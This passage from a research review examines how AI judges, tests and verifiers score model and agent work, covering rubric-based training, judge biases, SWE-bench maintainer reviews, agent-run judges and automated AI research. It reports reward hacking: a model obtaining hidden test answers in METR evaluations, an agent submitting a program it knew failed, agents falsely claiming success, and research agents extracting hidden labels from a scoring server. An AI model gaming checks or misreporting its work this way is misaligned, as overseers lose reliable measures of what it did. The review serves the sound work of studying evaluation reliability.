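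The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. Judges credited a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, credited a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Two judges of different strength may therefore have much the same weaknesses, which would make one less likely to catch what the other misses.

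### Who scored the gains from rubrics

Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 training method, uses a judge's rating of the model's response against a prompt-specific rubric as the reward. Several newer methods build on it, all of which change the model's weights. They mostly address tasks without an answer key, so what a reported gain means depends on who did the final scoring.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five times with the same rubrics but a different judge each time. Its HealthBench score was 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after. The gap between the best and worst results was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge. They then combined two judges to get a better reward.

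*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using a frozen copy of the original model as the only judge. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and the frozen copy compares them in pairs on one criterion, such as plot coherence. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In creative writing, the method adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, while the older criteria share the rest.

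*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompts as well as the rubrics. A broad request such as "explain machine learning" leads to vague criteria. If a model just makes the request more specific, it often refers to a document that doesn't exist, and the rubric then tests little more than whether the answer is a refusal. QUBRIC instead takes key points from four other models' answers and builds a concrete scenario that requires them. It derives the criteria from what a stronger model's answer contains and the trained model's answer lacks.

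In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria for an LLM judge.

The table compares some of the results. The starting point is the model before rubric training, except for Bansal and colleagues, who compare a model trained with the rubric to one trained without it.

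| Study and task | Judge in training | Final scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, health conversations | GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.257 to 0.364 |
| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Frozen copy of the model | Three professional annotators | Preferred in 70.5% of pairs |
| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Frozen copy of the model | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3.2 | Preferred in 69.3%, 59.2% and 65.4% of pairs |
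| Zhang and colleagues (QUBRIC), Chinese law | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 to 62.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues (QUBRIC), reasoning about stories | Qwen3-235B | Answer key | 64.5 to 68.8 |
| Bansal and colleagues, answers based on a search | LLM with the experts' rubric | Two outside judges without the rubric | 0.743 to 0.755 |

The human result for fiction is the best evidence that a learned judge can improve open-ended work. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently favoured the trained model 70.5% of the time, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were responding to real differences. But they compared the trained model only with its own untrained version, a small model, and not with a model trained on ordinary rubrics.

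The measured gain also depends on whether the judge compares stories in pairs or scores each one separately against a rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's story in 59.2% of pairs, but its rubric scores were 40.0 for the trained model and 40.8 for the untrained one.

Rubric Curriculum RL raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for Rubrics as Rewards. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, it raised the score by 25.4%. These gains are harder to interpret because Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model may partly have learned what this benchmark rewards.

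QUBRIC used a different judge for the final scoring, although an older Claude model was among the four that supplied key points. A judge's bias cannot explain the 4.3-point gain on reasoning about stories, because those answers were scored against an answer key. The gain is encouraging because the training data contained no such problems. However, all the results on law and stories come from single runs, and the model got slightly worse at following strict format instructions, which a program can check.

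Bansal and colleagues took shared bias most seriously. They noted that the training judge's own score is bound to rise, so it is weak evidence of improvement. They added two outside judges from different model families, which were given a reference answer but no rubric. Both recorded a small improvement, whether the system used three search results or ten. The share of questions with a correct passage among the top three results also rose, from 71.9% to 74.0%. This gain is modest, but it is much more credible than a larger one measured only by the training judge.

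Re-scoring can also make a gain disappear. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a system that improves its own program for making explainer videos without changing the model's weights. When the videos were scored repeatedly against the rubric, the new version led by only 0.8 points across eight topics, on a scale from 20 to 100, which is well within chance. On one topic, a poem, two other judges and one of the researchers preferred the old version. The paper concludes that a learned judge is useful as an "advisor" to a self-improvement loop but is a poor "oracle".

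### Biases that judges share

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and random noise. The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or statements that the answer is correct. Training goes wrong when it increases the bias instead of the quality.

A second judge can reveal this if it does not have the same bias. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another family both score the model every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is a warning sign that a constant bias in either judge cannot produce. However, if both judges give longer answers higher scores, both scores rise as the answers get longer, and the gap stays small.

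Several experiments have tested whether judges favour their own work. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that can process images graded their own and each other's conversations. After correction for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, the models gave themselves an average bonus of 2.6 points, and the weakest gave itself 12.9. With one judge per model, such a bonus can hide the weaknesses of the models that most need improvement.

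The bias can extend to related models. *K-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real scientific requests and scores them with three judges, two of which also compete. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank itself first, and it gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other two gave 8.15 and 8.29. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

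A detailed rubric may reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade each other's answers against a rubric. Neither favoured its own by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and longer answers did not score higher for their length. Scores still differed less between judges from the same family, by 0.021 on average compared with 0.039 across families. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that rubrics did not remove the bias on HealthBench. One Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, although the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family. Because the bias varies between models, each judge needs to be tested for it.

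Bias towards length has had the most visible effect on training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they averaged 4,742, and 97% of them hit the length limit. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect with a conventional reward model, which they tried as an alternative to QUBRIC. The answers grew beyond the benchmark's limit, and the score on hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought the score back to 71.4, so training produced almost none of the expected gain.

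Judges that compare two answers can also favour one because it comes first or second, so careful studies randomise the order. Formulaic answers are another risk, and the model that produced little more than "Thought Process:" is the extreme case. Motwani and colleagues saw a milder form in fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray words from other languages.

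### How much the remedies help

Averaging the ratings of several judges is the most obvious remedy, but it helped little on its own. Liu and colleagues trained one model on the average rating of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. It scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the scores from training on each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338).

The judges' disagreements were more useful. When two ratings of an answer differed too much, its reward was replaced with the average of its group, so that the answer had no influence on training. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. With another pair of judges, this method was combined with giving less weight to a judge when the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings showed high uncertainty. The combination reached 0.364.

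There is reason for caution about that last figure, because GPT-4o-mini was one of the two training judges and also did the final scoring. On GPQA, which has an answer key, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. Using two judges thus added only 0.006 there, compared with 0.025 when GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Shared bias between the training judge and the scorer would produce this pattern, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

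Pairwise comparison helped more in fiction. Motwani and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 chose each trained model's response over the untrained model's on FictionBench, a set of story prompts.

| Reward | Fixed rubric | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparison in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

When a judge scores each answer separately, a model can reach the maximum score, after which the scores no longer distinguish its answers. In a comparison, one answer must still win, and the standard rises as the model improves. In fiction, pairwise comparison helped more than adding criteria gradually, which made little difference. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually helped more, raising the gain from 8.3% to 13.4%, and pairwise comparison then raised it to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score medical criteria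 reliably one answer at a time, because many of them involve checking whether the answer contains a certain fact.

Changing the rubric is meant to keep the model from over-optimising any single criterion. When Motwani and colleagues trained on one criterion alone, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps. Changing the criteria has erratic effects, however. Dropping criteria at random raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it on another writing benchmark from 61.1% to 55.4%. Adding criteria one at a time, in three random orders, produced win rates on that second benchmark ranging from 51.4% to 72.1%.

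A length penalty is easy to add and worked well for Liu and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score on a part of HealthBench from 0.296 to 0.314. It addresses only one bias, which the developer has to know about beforehand.

None of these methods replaces human raters who had no part in the training. Such raters are expensive, and experts often disagree about creative writing, but asking them is the most direct way to find out whether people like the result. A few hundred comparisons at the end of a run also cost far less than human ratings throughout it.

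### Judges weaker than the generator

Developers may soon need to evaluate work that no available judge could have produced. The experiments with answer keys gave reason to worry about this, because both test suites and an LLM judge missed a larger share of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak generator's.

However, over-optimisation has not clearly got worse with larger generators. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with only 12 million parameters to optimise models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the reward model overrated them by almost the same amount. Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same when training models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical rubrics with the weak judge. At each size, about 39% of new credits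 were wrong at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a stronger generator's mistakes can be harder to detect before training begins even if the judge's errors then grow no faster than they would with a weaker generator. The evidence on training is thin, with two or three model sizes in each experiment. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

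Even weak judges have often been useful. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the small verifier worked by detecting rough signs of a bad solution.

Motwani and colleagues found that a model can improve its fiction by judging its own work, both at test time and in training. At test time, Qwen3-4B wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, these selected stories beat single drafts, and by a wider margin when there were more drafts to choose from. Training with the frozen 4-billion-parameter judge raised the model's win rate against an untrained model twice its size from 12% to 40%, again as judged by GPT-5.2.

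In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, even training with the weak judge left the model better on HealthBench than when it started. The model kept three quarters of its best gain, and would have kept all of it if training had stopped at the peak. The later decline did not show in the training judge's score, which kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. At intervals during training, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel of three stronger judges rated the model highest.

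This signal can show that a model has stopped learning to satisfy its rubric, but not whether the rubric rewards the right things. In the same study, even the model trained with the strong judge improved mainly in completeness, and judges without the rubric rated its answers as less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Each of these experiments also had something better than the weak judge to reveal the weak judge's errors, such as an answer key, a larger reward model or a panel of frontier models. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to check against, so for work without an answer key, they must rely on people or wait to see how the work turns out.

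## Agent work that passed automatic checks

An agent's work can pass automatic checks and still be useless to the people who asked for it. Several studies have measured how often this happens by having people inspect work that passed. The best evidence comes from software, where developers have long used both automatic tests and human review.

### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and, without seeing the tests, writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The patch passes if it makes the tests for that problem succeed and doesn't break any that passed before.

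In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the projects would accept such patches. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025 and addressed 95 of the problems. METR added 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch.

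The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so about a third of the previously accepted work failed a second review. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

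Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjusted figure could still be somewhat too large, because maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already part of their project. That would have raised the 68% and lowered every model's adjusted score. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and real projects often require tests.

Maintainers rejected patches because the code was poor, because it broke something else, or because it did not solve the problem. The tests are meant to check whether a patch works, so passing one that leaves the bug in place is a false acceptance that better tests could catch. A patch that works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions still fails the maintainers' standard, and more tests of the same kind would not catch it.

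The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had few additional patches accepted, but poor code was now the only fault in many patches that would previously have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models of its time, so passing the tests and writing acceptable code are partly separate skills.

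Many of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each patch was to one they could accept. Even when it counted every patch rated at least 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

There is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

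METR does not claim to have found a lasting limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the faults, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The result is stronger evidence of a weakness in the tests. A search that used them to choose a patch could not distinguish patches that maintainers want from those they would reject, so extra attempts could raise the test score much faster than the number of usable patches.

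### Tests that reject good work

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected valid work.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a very different result from an audit of harder problems. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). The audit left out the other 362 problems, which o3 had mostly solved, so the 59.4% is not an estimate of their flaw rate.

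In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the description does not mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. In one case, the original patch fixed three bugs. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

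A model can pass tests like these by remembering the original patch. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced an option that the problem didn't mention. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because its tests can reject good work and reward memorisation.

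OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. If so, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

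Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete patches could pass. The engineers reported this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review reported it in 4.1%. False acceptances are probably harder to find than false rejections, because people have a reason to check the tests when a patch fails but rarely do so when one passes. OpenAI's first audit started from problems that a model often failed, so it could reveal little about tests that were too lenient.

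### Passing a check without doing the task

Every automatic check measures something narrower than the task. An agent can exploit this by finding out what the check measures and producing only that, by interfering with the check, or by writing something that works only in the cases the check covers. Deliberate exploits like these pass far more often than accidental mistakes, so the false accept rate depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the check.

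METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

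The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the cheating runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures robust, and all of them depend on how much cheating it detected.

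METR's maintainer study shows that the choice of verifier can change a model's measured time horizon even when the model doesn't cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work.

It is not always clear whether an agent has exploited a check or just made a mistake. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes an agent asked to write a fast program for a standard calculation on small matrices. The program gave wrong results for some 2×2 matrices with entries of very different sizes. It still got full marks, because the benchmark's correctness tests used only one ordinary matrix of each size and its speed test didn't check the results. The paper calls this reward hacking. An innocent bug would look the same from outside, but the agent submitted the program after its own testing had revealed a failure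 of this kind.

### Judges that read the record of a run

For many tasks on websites, phones and office software, nobody has written a test. Instead, an LLM judge reads a record of the attempt, usually the agent's actions, stated reasoning and some screenshots, and decides whether it succeeded.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with those of experts on 1,302 web-agent runs. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The most precise judge recognised 83% of the successful runs. Hand-written rules, the official checks for these tasks, had a precision of 84% but recognised only 56% of the successful runs. One rule rejected a full sentence that named the right national park because the rule accepted only the name.

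Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge designed to avoid such mistakes. The judge writes a rubric from the task before it sees the run, so the agent's actions cannot influence the criteria. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A separate step checks for harmful extras, such as a warranty the user never asked for.

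The table compares this judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older designs on 106 web runs that outside annotators labelled. The last column gives the ceiling from the success formula for a task that the agent completes one time in ten, assuming the error rates stay the same on such tasks.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 14% |
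| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 25% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 20% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 49% |

Running the older designs on a newer model helped, but using the better design helped more. On another 140 runs, the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failed runs. Rosset and colleagues also used those runs to refine the system, so the 8% rate is probably a better estimate for new tasks. Even at 8%, if an agent rarely completes a task, about half of the runs accepted for that task would be failures.

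The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This is an achievement, but it also shows how uncertain the labels are. After the annotators read the verifier's reasons, they reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes, and judged eight of them to be failures under their own guidelines.

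LLM judges of phone agents have similar error rates. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 labelled runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and a simple method that showed the model a sample of screenshots did as well as more elaborate ones. The errors that most methods shared were mainly false rejections when the judge was GPT-5-mini and mainly false acceptances when it was a Qwen model.

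With GPT-5-mini, a panel of all six methods recognised 93% of successful runs with 90% precision when at least three methods had to accept a run. Requiring five to accept raised precision to 95% but cut the share of successful runs recognised to 67%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small phone agent with four sources of reward. It succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks when hand-written rules supplied the reward, compared with 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% under three LLM judges. More accurate judges generally produced better agents. The experiment is good evidence that judge errors matter in training, but it may overstate the benefit of rules because the same rules also did the final scoring, which gave the agent trained on them an advantage.

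### When agreement is high

Some studies report much better agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge with a rubric agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 phone runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives its judge notes on how to grade each task and reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 to 0.92. The study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raised the figure somewhat.

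The difference is probably due to how specific the question is. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on narrow points, such as whether a coding agent had read certain files. They had trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking everything it did across a long log. A detailed rubric breaks a broad question into narrow ones, but someone has to write it well.

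A program that can inspect the result directly still has an advantage over an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared purpose-written checkers with an LLM judge on 120 computer tasks, using the same checklist for both. The checkers, which read the application's exact state, matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the judge, which worked from screenshots, matched it on 95.

Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. If 95% of an agent's runs are fine, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time and finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that handle transactions for real users, argues that most research measures whether a judge ranks work as people do and neglects which defects the judge misses. It recommends using the measured rate of missed defects to correct reported quality.

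Automatic judges can also be too strict. In *iOSWorld* (2026), people and the main judge disagreed on 148 rubric criteria across 128 phone runs. The judge was too lenient on 79 of these criteria and too strict on 69. Such errors can nearly cancel out in an average score, but not when the judge has to choose a single run.

### Choosing among several runs

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging test of best-of-N. The system turns each run into a short account of what every action changed on the screen. A model then reads all the accounts together and picks one run. On 361 of the 369 desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, single runs with GPT-5 succeeded 62.6% of the time, and choosing among ten runs raised this to 69.9%.

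The improvement depended on comparing the runs with each other. With the cheaper GPT-5 Mini, single runs succeeded 49.8% of the time, and the judge that compared runs reached 60.2% with ten runs. A version of WebJudge that scored each run separately reached only 50.4%, and its results levelled off after about four runs and fell at around ten.

Having a successful run available on more tasks did not always lead to better choices by the judge. With one run from each of four models, at least one run succeeded on 80.5% of the tasks, and the judge's choice succeeded on 68.4%. With two runs each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on slightly fewer tasks (79.1%), but the judge's choice succeeded on 71.6%.

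On the 159 tasks where the ten GPT-5 runs included both successes and failures, the judge chose a success 78.4% of the time, according to the benchmark's scripts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected the choices the scripts marked as wrong and decided that most were right, which raised the figure to 92.8%. The scripts do reject some valid solutions, but the researchers report no similar inspection of the choices the scripts accepted, so the correction could only raise the figure.

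Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found less benefit across search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one run to four raised coverage by about half on average, but every method of choosing a run scored well below coverage, and some got worse as the number of runs grew. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models judging their own runs. That comparison may favour the models, because the self-judging measure covered only correct runs and so did not penalise a model for accepting wrong ones.

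Choosing among many candidates is harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents on sets of one verified run and four to seven flawed ones. The judges picked the verified run less often from these sets than when it was paired with a single flawed run. Accuracy on pairs therefore tends to overstate how well a judge will do at best-of-N selection.

A judge can do better if it runs its own checks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* derives a list of requirements from the task without seeing the agent's account of its work, then tests them in a saved copy of the agent's final environment. If it cannot run a check, it reports the requirement as unverified. It chose among five runs for each of 89 command-line tasks and found a successful one on 80, compared with 74 for Kwok and colleagues' scoring method with the same model. Only 86 of the tasks had a successful run. However,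 when several runs tied for first, the study counted the task as solved if any of them had succeeded, which favours a method with few possible verdicts.

The same system can also send its objections to an agent that is still working. This raised the number of command-line tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87, but took about ten times as long. The study did not test whether the agent would have solved as many tasks by using the extra time in another way.

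### From code to released software

If accepted code often needs more work, the amount of finished software should rise less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose findings MIT Sloan summarised in September, estimate that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same projects, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

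The maintainers' rejections would lead one to expect this pattern, but it has other possible causes. Teams may put more changes into each release, or spend the extra activity on experiments they never meant to publish. People also have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide what to release, and these steps could hold back releases even if every patch were good.

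## AI research judged by experts and by later results

A program can check whether the code for an experiment runs and whether a score has gone up. Only experts or later results can settle whether the question was worth asking and whether the conclusion follows. Studies of AI agents that do AI research differ in how much people decided for the agents in advance. In some studies, researchers gave the agents a problem and a score to raise, while in others they gave them a question and asked for a paper.

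### A set problem with a set score

In the most successful project, people fixed almost everything beforehand. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models and the task of predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

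PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed methods, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97.

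In this large search, the agents did much better when each started from a different, loosely worded direction. When they all chose their own, they soon converged on similar ideas. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the PGR without assigned directions was almost triple the researchers' 0.23. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and that the bottleneck could then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

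Evaluation was already a problem in this project. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others extracted hidden labels from the server by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. On a coding task where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Capping submissions prevented them only when the cap was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

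The server was a verifier that calculated every PGR correctly, but the criterion was weak because it rewarded any way of predicting those particular labels. Unlimited scoring also made the test set part of the search, so a high score on it was weaker evidence of how a method would do on new data.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

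Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it, well below the best. They may therefore never have tested the strongest method at production scale.

The method that failed estimates which of the weak model's labels are wrong, partly from which response the strong model already prefers. On the production data, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences too crudely by asking the model only for a one-word choice between the responses.

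One unsuccessful trial of one method is weak evidence about whether agents can find methods that work on large models. But it does show how narrow the original result was. The PGR of 0.97 showed only that the method worked for one pair of small models and one kind of data, whereas developers want methods for models they have not yet built.

Combining several benchmarks into one score seems to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. They used three to five benchmarks for each kind. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 90% on three benchmarks and nothing on a fourth would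 score zero, so agents could not succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were far smaller than frontier models. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

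The comparison with people is less informative. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for human researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement noise were normally distributed, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

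### How often a run succeeds

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, repeated each task to measure how reliable agents are, which a project's best method alone does not show. They took five prize-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. An agent had 12 to 24 hours to invent a method that beat the older ones.

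An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, three on each of five tasks. It completed only 26.5% of the subtasks on average. Its common faults included impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak ideas. But the successful run, on explaining a model's predictions from time series, beat the human researchers' published method.

The scoring scripts can identify a winning run like that one, so repeated attempts would help if each run had some chance of success. If that chance were 1 in 15 for every run, ten runs would produce at least one winner about half the time. But all 12 runs on the other four tasks failed to beat the older methods, so even a perfect verifier would have had no good method to choose there.

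ResearchGym differs from the weak-to-strong project partly in resources. It allowed each run only $10 to $20 of model use, and GPT-5 is now several generations old. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 similarly succeeded occasionally but not reliably.

### A human discovery as the yardstick

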